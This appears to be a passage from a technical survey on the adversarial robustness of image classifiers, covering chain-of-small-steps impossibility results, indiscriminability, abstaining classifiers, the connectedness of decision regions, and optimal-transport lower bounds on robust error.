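where the λs are the variances along the principal directions. If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is k. An ordinary network had a ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while photographs of a single class have about 10. The most robust networks still had about 250. Across networks, a lower ratio went with higher robust accuracy, and only at the lowest ratios did some of the generated pictures look like a recognisable dog, horse or deer.

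Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks confidently accept exponentially more pictures than people do, and that this is why a picture of one class is always close to the region of another. The correlation is informative, but the ratio is not a dimension in the topological sense. A person still sees a cat after a tiny change to any of the 3,072 values, so the set of pictures that a person would call a cat extends in all 3,072 directions, as the network's set does. The two sets differ in how far they extend. The comparison also uses photographs from a dataset to represent human perception, and these are only a small part of what people would accept as a cat. If a network needs only a small change to accept random noise as a cat, the resulting pictures keep nearly all the spread of the original noise, so a high ratio and a short distance to the class are partly the same measurement.

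## Why connected inputs limit robustness

Even a classifier that used exactly the features a person uses could not satisfy every robustness requirement. Suppose any allowed input can be reached from any other through a series of allowed inputs, with each step no longer than some fixed distance. A classifier that never changes its label within that distance must then give every allowed input the same label.

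### Chains of small steps

Suppose f has fixed-radius robustness with radius ε, so any two allowed inputs less than ε apart get the same label. Let x be a picture that f labels "3", and let x' be any other allowed input. An ε-chain from x to x' is a finite sequence of allowed inputs

x = x₀, x₁, x₂, …, x_N = x'

in which each is less than ε from the next. Since f labels x₀ "3", it also labels x₁ "3". It must then label x₂ "3" as well, and after N steps the same reasoning reaches x'. If ε-chains join every pair of allowed inputs, f labels all of them "3".

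Hornischer's Theorem 1 draws this conclusion for any path-connected set of allowed inputs. Let p be a path from x to x', with time running from 0 to 1. A continuous function on a closed, bounded interval is uniformly continuous, so a single δ > 0 works for the whole path: any two times less than δ apart give inputs less than ε apart. If we pick N with 1/N < δ, the inputs p(0), p(1/N), p(2/N), …, p(1) form an ε-chain. Hornischer states the theorem for any behaviour of an AI system that counts as trustworthy, assuming that trustworthy behaviour is robust. The system then shows the behaviour on every allowed input or on none. (A more general theorem in the same paper does without path-connectedness.)

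Connectedness is enough to guarantee an ε-chain between any two inputs. The set of inputs reachable from x by ε-chains is open, since every input less than ε from a reachable input is also reachable. The set of unreachable inputs is open too, because any input less than ε from an unreachable one must itself be unreachable. A connected set cannot be split into two non-empty open parts, and x is reachable from itself, so every input is reachable. Some disconnected sets also have ε-chains between all their points. Removing the line s = 0.5 splits the square of shapes and backgrounds into two pieces, but pictures on opposite sides of the missing line can be arbitrarily close, so an ε-chain can still cross it.

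If every image with pixel values between 0 and 1 is allowed, the chains are short. A straight line from one image to another can be divided into 32 equal steps. Each pixel changes by at most 1 in total, so it changes by at most 1/32 = 0.03125 per step, just under the common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 ≈ 0.03137. A classifier that gives the two images different labels must therefore change its label within at least one of these steps. In ℓ2, all-black and all-white images of CIFAR-10 size are √3,072 ≈ 55.4 apart, and 393 steps of less than 36/255 join them. The argument also covers stored images with 256 levels per pixel, although they don't form a connected set. Any stored image can be reached from any other in 37 steps that change each pixel by at most seven levels, which is below the 8/255 limit.

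The proof does not show how many of these label changes there are or whether they matter. On the straight line from an image of a dog to one of a cat, the change may occur in a blend that no camera would produce. The argument also applies to the oracle, since a person who had to label every blend would switch from "dog" to "cat" somewhere. The problem is therefore the robustness requirement rather than any particular classifier.

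### Heaps and luminosity

The argument has the same form as the sorites paradox. Taking one grain of sand from a heap seems to leave a heap, and repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Nobody can point to the grain that makes the difference. A classifier raises no such paradox because it gives every input a definite label, so we can find the step at which the label changes and reject the assumption that small steps never change the label.

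Hornischer compares the proof to an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A mental state is luminous if anyone in that state is in a position to know it. Suppose someone feels cold at dawn, gradually warms up, and feels hot at noon. If feeling cold is luminous, then whenever they feel cold, they can know it. For this knowledge to be reliable, they must also feel cold a millisecond later, when almost nothing has changed. Repeating this reasoning for each millisecond implies that they still feel cold at noon. Williamson concludes that feeling cold is not luminous. Similarly, if a classifier uses two labels on a connected set, its label for some input is not robust.

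### When the radius can vary

If every input instead needs only some positive robust radius, the chain argument fails because the permitted steps can shrink. For example, suppose the label changes at s = 0.5 and the chain starts from a picture with s = 0.3. If each step covers half the remaining distance, s takes the values 0.4, 0.45, 0.475 and so on, and no finite number of steps reaches the boundary.

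On a connected set, this weaker requirement still forces a single label if it applies to every label. Let U be the set of inputs labelled "3". Each input in U has a ball around it in which the label stays "3", so U is open. Every other input has a ball in which its own label stays fixed, so the rest of the set is open too. A connected set cannot be divided into two nonempty, disjoint open sets, so either U or the rest is empty.

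If the requirement applies only to the label "3", it just means that U must be open. A classifier on the square meets this requirement if it labels pictures "3" when s < 0.5 and "5" otherwise. The pictures with s = 0.5 have robust radius zero, but they don't count because they are labelled "5". A single behaviour can therefore be robust in this sense without being trivial. With a fixed radius, even a single robust behaviour must be trivial, because the chain argument uses only the robustness of the label "3".

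| What must be robust | Result on a connected set |
|---|---|
| Every label, fixed radius | Only one label occurs |
| One label, fixed radius | The label occurs everywhere or nowhere |
| Every label, variable radius | Only one label occurs |
| One label, variable radius | The label's region can be any open set |

Hornischer finds the last requirement too weak for pixels and suggests using a topology based on human judgments of similarity instead. If that topology is coarser, fewer regions are open, so the requirement on a single label becomes stricter. The third row does not change, because the set stays connected.

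### Inputs that people cannot tell apart

A numerical threshold such as 8/255 is only a substitute for what people notice. *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (Kamberov, 2025) starts instead from Williamson's definition, in which two inputs are indiscriminable to a person at a given time if the person cannot then acquire or use the knowledge that they are distinct. This relation is reflexive and symmetric, but it need not be transitive. The set of inputs indiscriminable from x is written N(x), and its members other than x are the Doppelgängers of x.

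A Doppelgänger is adversarial if the classifier gives it a different label from x. For example, Kamberov shows two cat pictures that most people cannot tell apart, but the network MobileNetV2 labels one "tabby" and the other "Persian". An adversarial Doppelgänger need not have the same true label as x, unlike an adversarial example in the sense used so far.

The transitive closure of indiscriminability links any two inputs that are joined by a chain of Doppelgängers. A classifier without adversarial Doppelgängers must give all linked inputs the same label, by the same argument as for ε-chains. If the linked inputs form p groups, such a classifier can use at most p labels, regardless of how it is trained.

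Kamberov also counts the classifiers that have no adversarial Doppelgängers. Their number is S(p, m), a Stirling number of the second kind, which is the number of ways to sort p groups into m non-empty collections. For four groups and two labels it is 7, or 14 if it matters which collection gets which label. If the four groups together contain 100 inputs, there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 2 ways to label them using both labels, so these classifiers are extremely rare.

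### Brightness and Weber's law

Weber's law gives an example in which all inputs form one group. It states that the smallest difference people notice is a fixed fraction of the original quantity. Suppose the fraction is 0.1 and the inputs are lights with brightness between 1 and 10. Two lights are then indiscriminable if the brighter one is less than 1.1 times as bright as the other. Multiplying the brightness by 10^(1/25), about 1.096, goes unnoticed, and 25 such steps lead from 1 to 10. Every classifier that calls some of these lights "dim" and others "bright" therefore has adversarial Doppelgängers.

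Even so, most lights may be unaffected. If the classifier switches from "dim" to "bright" at 3, only lights between about 2.73 and 3.3 have a Doppelgänger with the other label. These make up 6.4% of all lights when brightness is uniformly distributed. Kamberov calls this set the region of conceptual ambiguity and notes that attacks restricted to Doppelgängers can succeed on at most this share of inputs. But a classifier can be highly accurate and still have an adversarial Doppelgänger for every input, for instance if it makes one rare mistake in each set of indiscriminable inputs.

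Kamberov generates a topology from indiscriminability by declaring every set N(x) open, along with all finite intersections of these sets and all unions of the results. No pseudometric produces this topology for the lights. Every N(x) that contains the light of brightness 1 is an interval from 1 up to at least 1.1, so it also contains the light of brightness 1.05. Hence every open set that contains 1 also contains 1.05. If the topology came from a pseudometric, every ball around 1 would contain 1.05, so the distance between them would be zero. Every open set containing 1.05 would then also contain 1. But the open set N(1.12) runs from about 1.02 to 1.23, so it contains 1.05 and not 1.

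The topology also loses some of the information in the indiscriminability relation. Suppose five hues form a circle, and each is indiscriminable only from its two neighbours. The neighbourhoods of the hues on either side of a given hue overlap only in that hue, so each single hue is an open set and every labelling is continuous. But chains of neighbours join all five hues, so any labelling that uses two labels gives some pair of neighbours different labels, which makes them adversarial Doppelgängers. Kamberov correctly states that a classifier without adversarial Doppelgängers is continuous in this topology, but the example shows that a continuous classifier can still have them.

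Kamberov separately defines a distance that does capture the requirement of having no adversarial Doppelgängers. If the shortest chain between two inputs has n steps, their distance is n/(1 + n), and if no chain joins them, it is 1. Doppelgängers are at distance 1/2 and inputs two steps apart are at distance 2/3, so the requirement is the same as fixed-radius robustness with ε = 2/3 under this metric. The impossibility for the lights is therefore another case of the ε-chain argument, even though no pseudometric induces their topology.

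### Hypersensitive classifiers

Suppose the groups do allow a correct labelling in which indiscriminable inputs always share a label. Kamberov calls a classifier hypersensitive if every input it gets wrong is an adversarial Doppelgänger. Kamberov shows that every sufficiently accurate classifier that makes errors is hypersensitive, provided that every set N(x) has at least some fixed positive probability.

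To see why, let a true class have probability 0.1 and let every N(x) have probability at least 0.001. Suppose the classifier gets more than 99% of the class right. Its errors in the class then have a probability below 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which is too small to fill any N(x). If x is one of these errors, N(x) lies within the class, so it contains an input that the classifier gets right. That input is indiscriminable from x, but the classifier gives it a different label. Likewise, if the classifier gets less than 1% of the class right, every input it gets right has a Doppelgänger that it gets wrong.

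A hypersensitive classifier can eliminate its adversarial Doppelgängers only by eliminating its errors, so Kamberov concludes that it cannot face a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of robustness. How often this applies depends on the probability of N(x). For photographs, this is the chance of drawing one that a person cannot tell from a given picture, which is tiny. If it were one in a billion, a class with probability 0.1 would need more than 99.999999% of its pictures classified correctly for the proof to apply.

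### Separated groups of inputs

The simplest way to avoid the impossibility is to allow fewer inputs. Hornischer sorts the allowed inputs into clusters, each made up of inputs connected by ε-chains. A classifier with fixed-radius robustness must give every input in a cluster the same label, which can be correct if each cluster belongs to a single class. Hornischer objects that some tasks have no such separation, because inputs with different true labels lie within ε of each other. Classes that are separated in a collection of pictures may also not be separated among all realistic pictures, since someone could write a digit halfway between a 3 and a 5 even if the collection contains none.

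Robustness can instead be required only at realistic inputs, but against every change of size up to ε, including changes that produce unrealistic inputs. Certified accuracy checks for this at each test picture. The chain then stops after one step, since the altered picture has to keep its label but need not be robust itself. However, this requires a larger gap between classes. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) observe in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that two inputs with different labels must be more than 2ε apart if a classifier is robust at both. Otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both and would need both labels. For changes of up to 8/255 in ℓ∞, realistic pictures of different classes would have to differ by more than 16/255 in at least one colour value.

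Letting the radius vary from input to input avoids any fixed gap, but a radius can then be too small to be useful. As a numerical substitute, Hornischer mentions taking the largest radius around each input within which the label stays the same, and averaging it over all inputs. This average can be high even if a few inputs have almost no protection.

### A label for abstaining

A classifier can also refuse to answer near a boundary. Leino and colleagues add a label ⊥, which means that the classifier abstains, and call a classifier F globally robust with radius ε if

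‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε implies F(x₁) = F(x₂), or F(x₁) = ⊥, or F(x₂) = ⊥.

A chain from a 3 to a 5 can now pass through inputs on which the classifier abstains. In the square, a classifier could answer "3" for s < 0.45 and "5" for s > 0.55, and abstain in between. Changing the shape by 0.1 or less then cannot switch the answer between "3" and "5". A classifier that always abstains is also globally robust, so accuracy must be measured as well as robustness.

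*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* reaches a similar result with tied scores. In its example, a function on the number line gives two classes equal scores between −1/2 and 1/2. If either label is acceptable when the scores tie, the function is robust with radius 1. Leino and colleagues' GloRo Net creates such a region by construction.

It starts from an ordinary network with a score yᵢ for each class i, where Kᵢ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of that score. If class j has the highest score, the score for abstaining is

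y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε].

The value y_⊥ is the highest score a rival class could reach, relative to class j, if every score changed as much as its bound allows within distance ε. The network outputs class j only if yⱼ is greater than y_⊥, and otherwise it abstains. In the earlier example, with scores of 2.0 and 0.8 and constants of 2, a radius of 0.25 gives y_⊥ = 1.8, so the network outputs class j. A radius of 0.4 gives y_⊥ = 2.4, so it abstains.

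Whenever the network answers, the margin bound guarantees that the underlying network's label is constant within ε of the input. Running this test with ε/2 is enough to make the answers globally robust with radius ε. If two inputs at most ε apart both receive answers, their midpoint is within ε/2 of each, so the underlying network gives all three the same label.

During training, ⊥ is an extra class that is never correct, so the network is penalized whenever it abstains on a training image. This pushes the strip away from the data. Leino and colleagues tested the method on four combinations of image dataset and ℓ2 radius.

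| Pictures | Radius | Correct before abstaining | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.5% | 22.4% |

The difference between the last two columns is the share of pictures that the underlying network classifies correctly but the full network abstains on. On CIFAR-10, this is almost one picture in five. The test is fast because the Lipschitz bounds are the same for every picture. Certifying the CIFAR-10 test pictures took 0.4 seconds, compared with about ten hours for randomized smoothing. The guarantees depend on those bounds being correct, and the audit described earlier found faults in this part of the GloRo program. Later networks based on Lipschitz bounds, such as LipNeXt, certify more CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet pictures at the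 same radius.

Abstaining does not remove the label changes that the chain argument predicts. If ⊥ counts as an ordinary label, some small step must still lead from an answer to an abstention. An attacker who cannot turn a stop sign into a speed limit sign may still be able to make the classifier abstain, so the surrounding system needs a safe response to abstentions. Kamberov warns of a related problem with adding an "NA" label for data unlike the training set. If the training data contain only some of the inputs in a linked group, the others can receive "NA" although they are indiscriminable from labelled ones. These inputs are adversarial Doppelgängers under Kamberov's definition but are exempt under the definition of Leino and colleagues.

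### Is the region of one label connected?

The chain argument concerns the whole set of allowed inputs. A separate question is whether the inputs that a network gives the same label form one connected region or many disconnected ones. Adversarial examples might seem to suggest disconnected regions. For instance, a slightly altered image of a bus that a network labels "puma" could lie in a small region far from any image of a real puma.

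Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, looked for paths between inputs that CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, gives the same label. They first tried a straight line. If the label changed along the line, they moved its midpoint by the smallest change that restored the label, then repeated the procedure on both halves. They found a path for every pair they tested, with 1,000 pairs in each of three settings: two ordinary pictures, an ordinary picture and an altered picture of another class, and an ordinary picture and altered random noise. A picture of a bus altered so that the network labels it a puma therefore appears to be connected to real pictures of pumas, although the label was checked only at sampled points along the paths.

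The regions are connected but not convex. Fawzi and colleagues found that a random mixture of two pictures with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, while mixtures of five or more usually lost it. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports similar results for pictures of ships that one network classified correctly: 89% of the straight lines between pairs stayed within the "ship" region, and paths of one or more such lines joined every pair. These results don't establish the paper's conclusion that the region is star-shaped, which would require a single point whose straight lines to every other point in the region stay inside it.

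For some networks, connected regions are a mathematical necessity. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, prove that every label's region is connected if three conditions hold:

- no hidden layer is wider than the input or than the layer before it;
- the weight matrices of the hidden layers have full rank;
- the activation function, which the network applies to each number in a hidden layer, is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value.

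The proof works backwards from the output. In the last hidden layer, the features that lead to a given label satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so they form a convex set, which is connected. Undoing an activation function of this kind keeps the set connected because the function's inverse is continuous. Undoing a full-rank linear map to a space of equal or lower dimension also keeps it connected, because this only adds the directions that the map ignores. Repeating these two steps for each layer shows that the inputs given that label form a connected set.

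These conditions exclude most current image networks because the usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and so is not strictly increasing. Nguyen and colleagues construct a ReLU network that meets the other conditions but has a disconnected region. They also show that a single hidden layer with one more unit than the input dimension can produce disconnected regions. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) studies how limited width affects the pieces of a region, including whether they can be bounded.

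Nguyen and colleagues argue that forced connections can cause adversarial examples. They rotated a picture of the digit 1, labelling it "red" at angles from −5° to 5° and "blue" at angles from 15° to 20° in either direction. The blue pictures form two separate groups, but a network with 784 hidden units, as many as there are pixels, has to connect them. The researchers altered a red picture slightly until the network labelled it blue. They then drew a straight line from the altered picture to a picture in each blue group, and the network labelled all 10,000 sampled points on each line blue. Many of the pictures along these lines looked like members of the red class.

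This shows that a blue path can pass close to red pictures, but the theorem does not require it to. The network has to connect the two groups somewhere in the space of all lists of 784 real numbers, so a path could go through static or leave the range of valid pixel values. The experiment also started from a known adversarial example, so it does not show that the connection caused that example. CaffeNet uses ReLU, so the theorem does not imply that its regions are connected, but Fawzi and colleagues found paths to adversarial examples in CaffeNet too.

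A connected region can still have holes. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested whether loops within a region can be filled in without leaving it. For each loop, they joined four pictures with the same label, stretched a mesh across the loop, and moved any mesh point with the wrong label back into the region. They refined the mesh until its patches passed a check at a resolution of about half a grey level per pixel. They filled all 6,000 loops, 1,000 in each of six ImageNet classifiers.

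When tested on an artificial region with a known hole, the method correctly failed to fill loops around the hole if its radius was at least half a grey level, but it missed smaller holes. On CIFAR-100, it filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights, within the same computing budget. The remaining loops are unresolved because more computing might have filled them. The researchers had to adjust the random networks' scores because these networks otherwise gave almost every picture the same label. The filled surfaces contain blends and repaired images that need not look realistic, so the results give little information about the shape of a region within the set of realistic pictures.

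Whether a label's region is connected does not determine whether the classifier is robust. The rule 0.9s + 0.3b > 0.6 divides the square into two connected regions without holes, but changing the background flips the label of many pictures. If the allowed inputs instead form six groups that are far apart, with alternating labels, each label's region has three separate pieces, yet every robust radius is large.

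Robustness depends on the distance to the decision boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured this distance for 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. For each picture, they searched for the smallest change that altered the label, then for the smallest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly across these directions, and it usually stayed small in random directions between them. In an ordinary network, even the fiftieth change was hard to see. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter, so changes became noticeable from about the twentieth direction. The training method affected the distance much more than the network's architecture or accuracy did.

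## When an accurate and robust classifier exists

If inputs of different classes are always at least some fixed distance apart, a decision boundary can stay far from the data, and one can write down a classifier that is always correct and robust. If the classes are closer than that or overlap, every classifier makes some errors under attack, and a formula gives the lowest possible error rate.

### Labelling by the nearest class

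Let A and B be the sets of inputs in two classes, and let D(x, A) be the infimum of the distances d(x, a) from x to the members a of A. This function has Lipschitz constant 1. For any inputs x and x' and any a in A, the triangle inequality gives

D(x, A) ≤ d(x, a) ≤ d(x, x') + d(x', a).

We can make d(x', a) as close as we like to D(x', A) by our choice of a, so D(x, A) ≤ d(x, x') + D(x', A). The same holds with x and x' exchanged. The proof also works for pseudometrics, since it doesn't require different points to be a positive distance apart.

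Suppose that every member of A is at least 2r from every member of B, and label each input by the nearer class. An input x in A has D(x, A) = 0 and D(x, B) ≥ 2r. With −D(x, A) and −D(x, B) as the class scores, the correct class leads by at least 2r, so by the margin bound with L = 1, the label cannot change at any distance below r. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves this for any number of classes. Its theorem also includes changes of exactly r, which is slightly too strong. If A contains only the number 0 and B only 2r, then r is equally far from both and can have only one label, so a change of exactly r alters the label of either 0 or 2r.

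In 2004, Ulrike von Luxburg and Olivier Bousquet used Lipschitz functions to build a theory of classification in metric spaces, with the inverse of the Lipschitz constant as the margin. Here the function (D(x, B) − D(x, A)) / 2r is at least 1 on A and at most −1 on B, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r. If the closest members of the two classes are exactly 2r apart, no function that meets these bounds has a smaller constant, because any such function must change by at least 2 over a distance of 2r. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) likewise points out that when two training examples of different classes nearly coincide, a network that classifies both correctly needs a large Lipschitz constant near them.

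In the square of shapes and backgrounds, let the 3s have s ≤ 0.4 and the 5s have s ≥ 0.6. The nearest-class rule under the person's distance switches at s = 0.5, so a picture with s = 0.4 keeps its label under any change of shape below 0.1. The nearest allowed "5" is 0.2 away, which is twice as far. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that any classifier on the allowed inputs can be extended to all inputs with at most this factor of two lost in robustness. The extension gives every other input the label of the nearest allowed one. If moving an allowed input x by v changes its label, then the allowed input y nearest to x + v has a different label from x. Since y is at least as close to x + v as x is, y lies within 2‖v‖ of x. Therefore ‖v‖ is at least half the distance from x to the nearest allowed input with a different label.

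Without a fixed gap, the nearest-class rule still gives each x in A a robust radius of at least D(x, B)/2. This is variable-radius robustness, as long as D(x, B) is never zero.

Under a pseudometric, the distance between two classes can be zero even when they share no members. For example, if the pseudometric compares only the backgrounds of images, a 3 and a 5 with the same background are at distance zero, so no classifier can be correct and robust on both.

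Irrelevant features can have the opposite effect, making a gap look wider than it is. Suppose every 3 also has a black background (b = 0) and every 5 a grey one (b = 1). Under d₁, which takes the larger of the two differences, the classes are now 1 apart, and the nearest-class rule has a robust radius of 0.5. But the rule labels the picture (0.4, 1) a "5", because the nearest 5 is 0.2 away and the nearest 3 is 1 away. For a person, this picture is at distance zero from (0.4, 0), which the rule labels a "3". So a wide gap in pixel values does not guarantee robustness to changes a person ignores.

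### Measured gaps between classes

Yang and colleagues measured the gaps between classes in four image datasets. For each training and test picture, they found the ℓ∞ distance to the closest training picture of another class. The table gives the smallest distances next to the attack size that researchers usually test. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet covers a subset of the ImageNet classes.

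| Dataset | Smallest gap, test to training | Smallest gap, training to training | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Every gap is more than twice the attack size, as the nearest-class construction requires. For CIFAR-10, half the smallest gap is 0.106, or 27 grey levels, while the usual attack size is 8 grey levels. For house numbers, half the smallest gap is 0.047, only one and a half times the attack size. That figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training pictures, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar exceptions.

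So a classifier can be both accurate and robust on these pictures. The measurements are weaker evidence about all the pictures that could occur, because adding pictures to a collection can shrink the smallest gap but never widen it. Yang and colleagues accept this but reply that very close pairs must at least be rare, since the test sets contain none. That seems right for new pictures from the same sources.

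The harder problem is that we have only examples of each class. Suppose a new picture is at distance t from the nearest training picture of its own class and at least 2r from all others. The other classes are then at least 2r − t farther away than the correct one, so the guaranteed radius is r − t/2. If t exceeds 2r, there is no guarantee, and the rule may pick the wrong class even without an attack. A gap between the classes therefore shows that a good boundary exists but does not help much in finding one.

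### Why trained networks fall short

Yang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them by changing the pictures by up to 0.031 in ℓ∞. TRADES is a training method that penalises differences between a network's outputs for a picture and an attacked version of it. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network relies less on details of the training pictures.

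| Training | Accuracy, test pictures | Accuracy under attack, training pictures | Accuracy under attack, test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% |

The robust methods come close to the theorem's guarantee on the training pictures, but most of that robustness disappears on new pictures. Dropout narrows the difference by 16 points for TRADES, mainly because the network does worse on the training pictures, and it does not help adversarial training at all (43.1% under attack). Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the task. Later networks do better. The 2023 network mentioned earlier keeps 71.1% accuracy at this attack size under stronger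 attacks. It still gets 29% of the test pictures wrong, although the dataset's measured gaps would allow a classifier with no errors.

Better training methods may not produce a robust classifier, because the training examples may not contain the necessary information. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any number n of training examples, there is a family of two-class problems that each have a classifier with 100% accuracy under attack. One algorithm always learns a classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy on these problems, but every learning algorithm averages below 51% accuracy under attack across the family.

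An accurate and robust classifier can exist even when a learner has too few examples to find it. In a simple example, 100n pictures are far apart, each has a label chosen by coin toss, and one faint added pixel reveals that label. A classifier that reads the pixel is always right, but an attacker can erase the pixel. A classifier that has memorised all 100n labels is both accurate and robust. A learner with n examples has seen at most 1% of the pictures, and once the attacker erases the pixel, it can only guess the labels of the rest. Its average accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 50.5%.

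The theorem shows that a robust classifier may not be learnable even when one exists and an accurate classifier is easy to learn. It does not show that this is true of CIFAR-10, because real photographs are not labelled by coin tosses. Yang and colleagues also cite less extreme examples from earlier work. Schmidt and colleagues describe a problem in which robustness takes more training examples than accuracy, and Bubeck and colleagues describe one in which it takes far more computation.

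### Overlapping classes

Suppose the two classes are equally likely, with inputs drawn from distributions P and Q, and an attacker can move each input by up to ε. Two inputs from different classes conflict if some point lies within ε of both. Whatever label the classifier gives that point, the attacker can cause an error by moving one of the two inputs there. The classifier therefore fails on at least one input of every conflicting pair.

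To turn this into a bound, we match as much of the probability of P as possible with conflicting probability of Q, using each bit of probability only once. If M is the largest share of each class that can be matched, the error under attack is at least M/2. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) prove in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* that, under mild technical conditions, some classifier achieves exactly this error. Finding the largest match is a problem in optimal transport, the theory behind the Kantorovich distance. Moving probability between two conflicting inputs costs 0, any other move costs 1, and the least total cost is 1 − M.

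In most spaces, one can recognise a conflict from the distance alone. Suppose the balls of radius ε around two inputs, with their edges included, meet exactly when the inputs are at most 2ε apart. The least possible error is then

E(ε) = ½ · max P(d(X, Y) ≤ 2ε),

where X has distribution P, Y has distribution Q, and the maximum is over all ways of drawing the two together. If the balls meet, the triangle inequality ensures that the centres are at most 2ε apart. The converse needs a midpoint, which always exists for lists of real numbers under an ℓp distance with p ≥ 1. Stored pictures can lack one. With ε equal to half a grey level, an attacker restricted to stored pictures cannot change anything, so two pictures one level apart do not conflict even though their distance is 2ε.

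For example, let class A consist of the numbers 0 and 4 and class B of 1 and 10, each with probability ½ within its class, and let ε = 1. Only 0 and 1 are at most 2 apart, so M = ½ and the least error is ¼. One classifier that achieves this error labels numbers from 3 to 5 as A and all others as B. It classifies 1, 4 and 10 correctly under every permitted attack but misclassifies 0, which makes up a quarter of all inputs.

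With ε = 1.5, the numbers 1 and 4 also conflict. The least error is still ¼, because both conflicts involve 1 and the classifier can err on 1 instead of 0. With ε = 3, the numbers 4 and 10 conflict too. Matching 0 with 1 and 4 with 10 now gives M = 1, so no classifier does better than a coin toss.

Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, extends the lower bound to more general attacks and derives a second formula for M. In the present notation,

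1 − M = sup over closed sets U of [ P(U) − Q(U₂ε) ],

where U₂ε is the set of points at most 2ε from U. One can read U as the inputs of class A that the classifier protects, at the price of giving up every input of class B within 2ε of them. In the example with ε = 1, protecting 4 costs nothing, so 1 − M = ½.

Dohmatob's own formula for an attacker with budget ε counts only pairs at most ε apart. This gives a valid lower bound, but not the exact value that the paper says it gives in spaces with midpoints. In the example with ε = 3, it leaves out the pair 4 and 10 and gives ¼ instead of ½. The formula is exact for an attacker with budget ε/2.

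Dohmatob defines pseudometrics at the start, but the main theorems assume a metric space. The lower bound also holds for pseudometrics, since the argument about conflicts uses only balls. For the exact value, one can merge all points at distance zero and apply the theorem to the resulting metric space, which always works for a finite collection of inputs. The formula then gives a positive error even for ε = 0 if inputs of different classes are at distance zero. If 3s and 5s differed only in background, every 3 would be at distance zero from some 5 of the same shape under the person's distance. If both classes also had the same distribution of shapes, the least error would be ½.

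The cost of moving probability is not a pseudometric. With ε = 1, the numbers 0 and 2 conflict, and so do 2 and 4, so moving probability within either pair costs 0. But 0 and 4 do not conflict, so moving probability between them costs 1, which violates the triangle inequality. Dohmatob calls the least total cost a distance between distributions, but it also violates the triangle inequality for the three distributions that each put all their probability on one of these numbers.

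Rough facts about the classes are sometimes enough to give a lower bound on the error. Suppose 95% of each class lies within t of a central point, and the two central points are a distance c apart. If 2ε is at least c + 2t, two inputs drawn independently from the two classes conflict at least 90% of the time, so every classifier has an error of at least 45% under attack. Dohmatob proves general versions of this argument. Another bound uses the Kantorovich distance W between the classes. At most a share W/(2ε) of the probability has to move farther than 2ε, so the error is at least ½(1 − W/(2ε)). In the example, W is 3.5, so for ε = 3 the bound is 0.21, well below the true value of ½.

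For two Gaussian classes like those discussed earlier, Bhagoji and colleagues calculate the lowest error any classifier can achieve under attack. They let the attacker shift both classes towards each other by a fixed amount, then match the probability mass that overlaps.

### The bound on real pictures

For a finite collection, a standard algorithm computes M. It links each picture of the first class to every conflicting picture of the second, then finds the largest number of links that share no picture. If there were 200 such links among 2,000 pictures of each class, any classifier would fail on at least 200 of the 4,000 pictures, or 5%.

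Bhagoji and colleagues computed this bound using 2,000 training pictures from each of two classes. They used the digits 3 and 7, and the classes with the same numbers in CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the bound for digits and clothing was almost always zero until ε reached 0.5. At that size an attacker can turn every picture uniformly grey, so the bound jumps to ½. For CIFAR-10 the bound became positive only when ε exceeded 0.2, while the defences of the time had shown robustness only up to 0.1.

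The ℓ2 bounds are more informative because they rise gradually. Networks trained against attacks made more errors than the bound requires, and the difference grew with the attack size, most clearly on CIFAR-10. Training failed completely at an ℓ2 attack size of 3.8 for digits, 4.8 for clothing and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. Yet CIFAR-10 has the most room between its classes, and reducing every classifier to guessing would take a much larger attack there than on the other two datasets.

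Classes can conflict even when the bound on a sample is zero. The best classifier for a sample can memorise it, so the lowest error on a sample is on average no higher than the lowest error on the full distribution. Dohmatob notes that the number of examples needed for a good estimate generally grows exponentially with the dimension. Each photograph has 3,072 values, so a few thousand photographs cannot rule out a much larger unavoidable error on the full distribution.

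### When most inputs lie near an error

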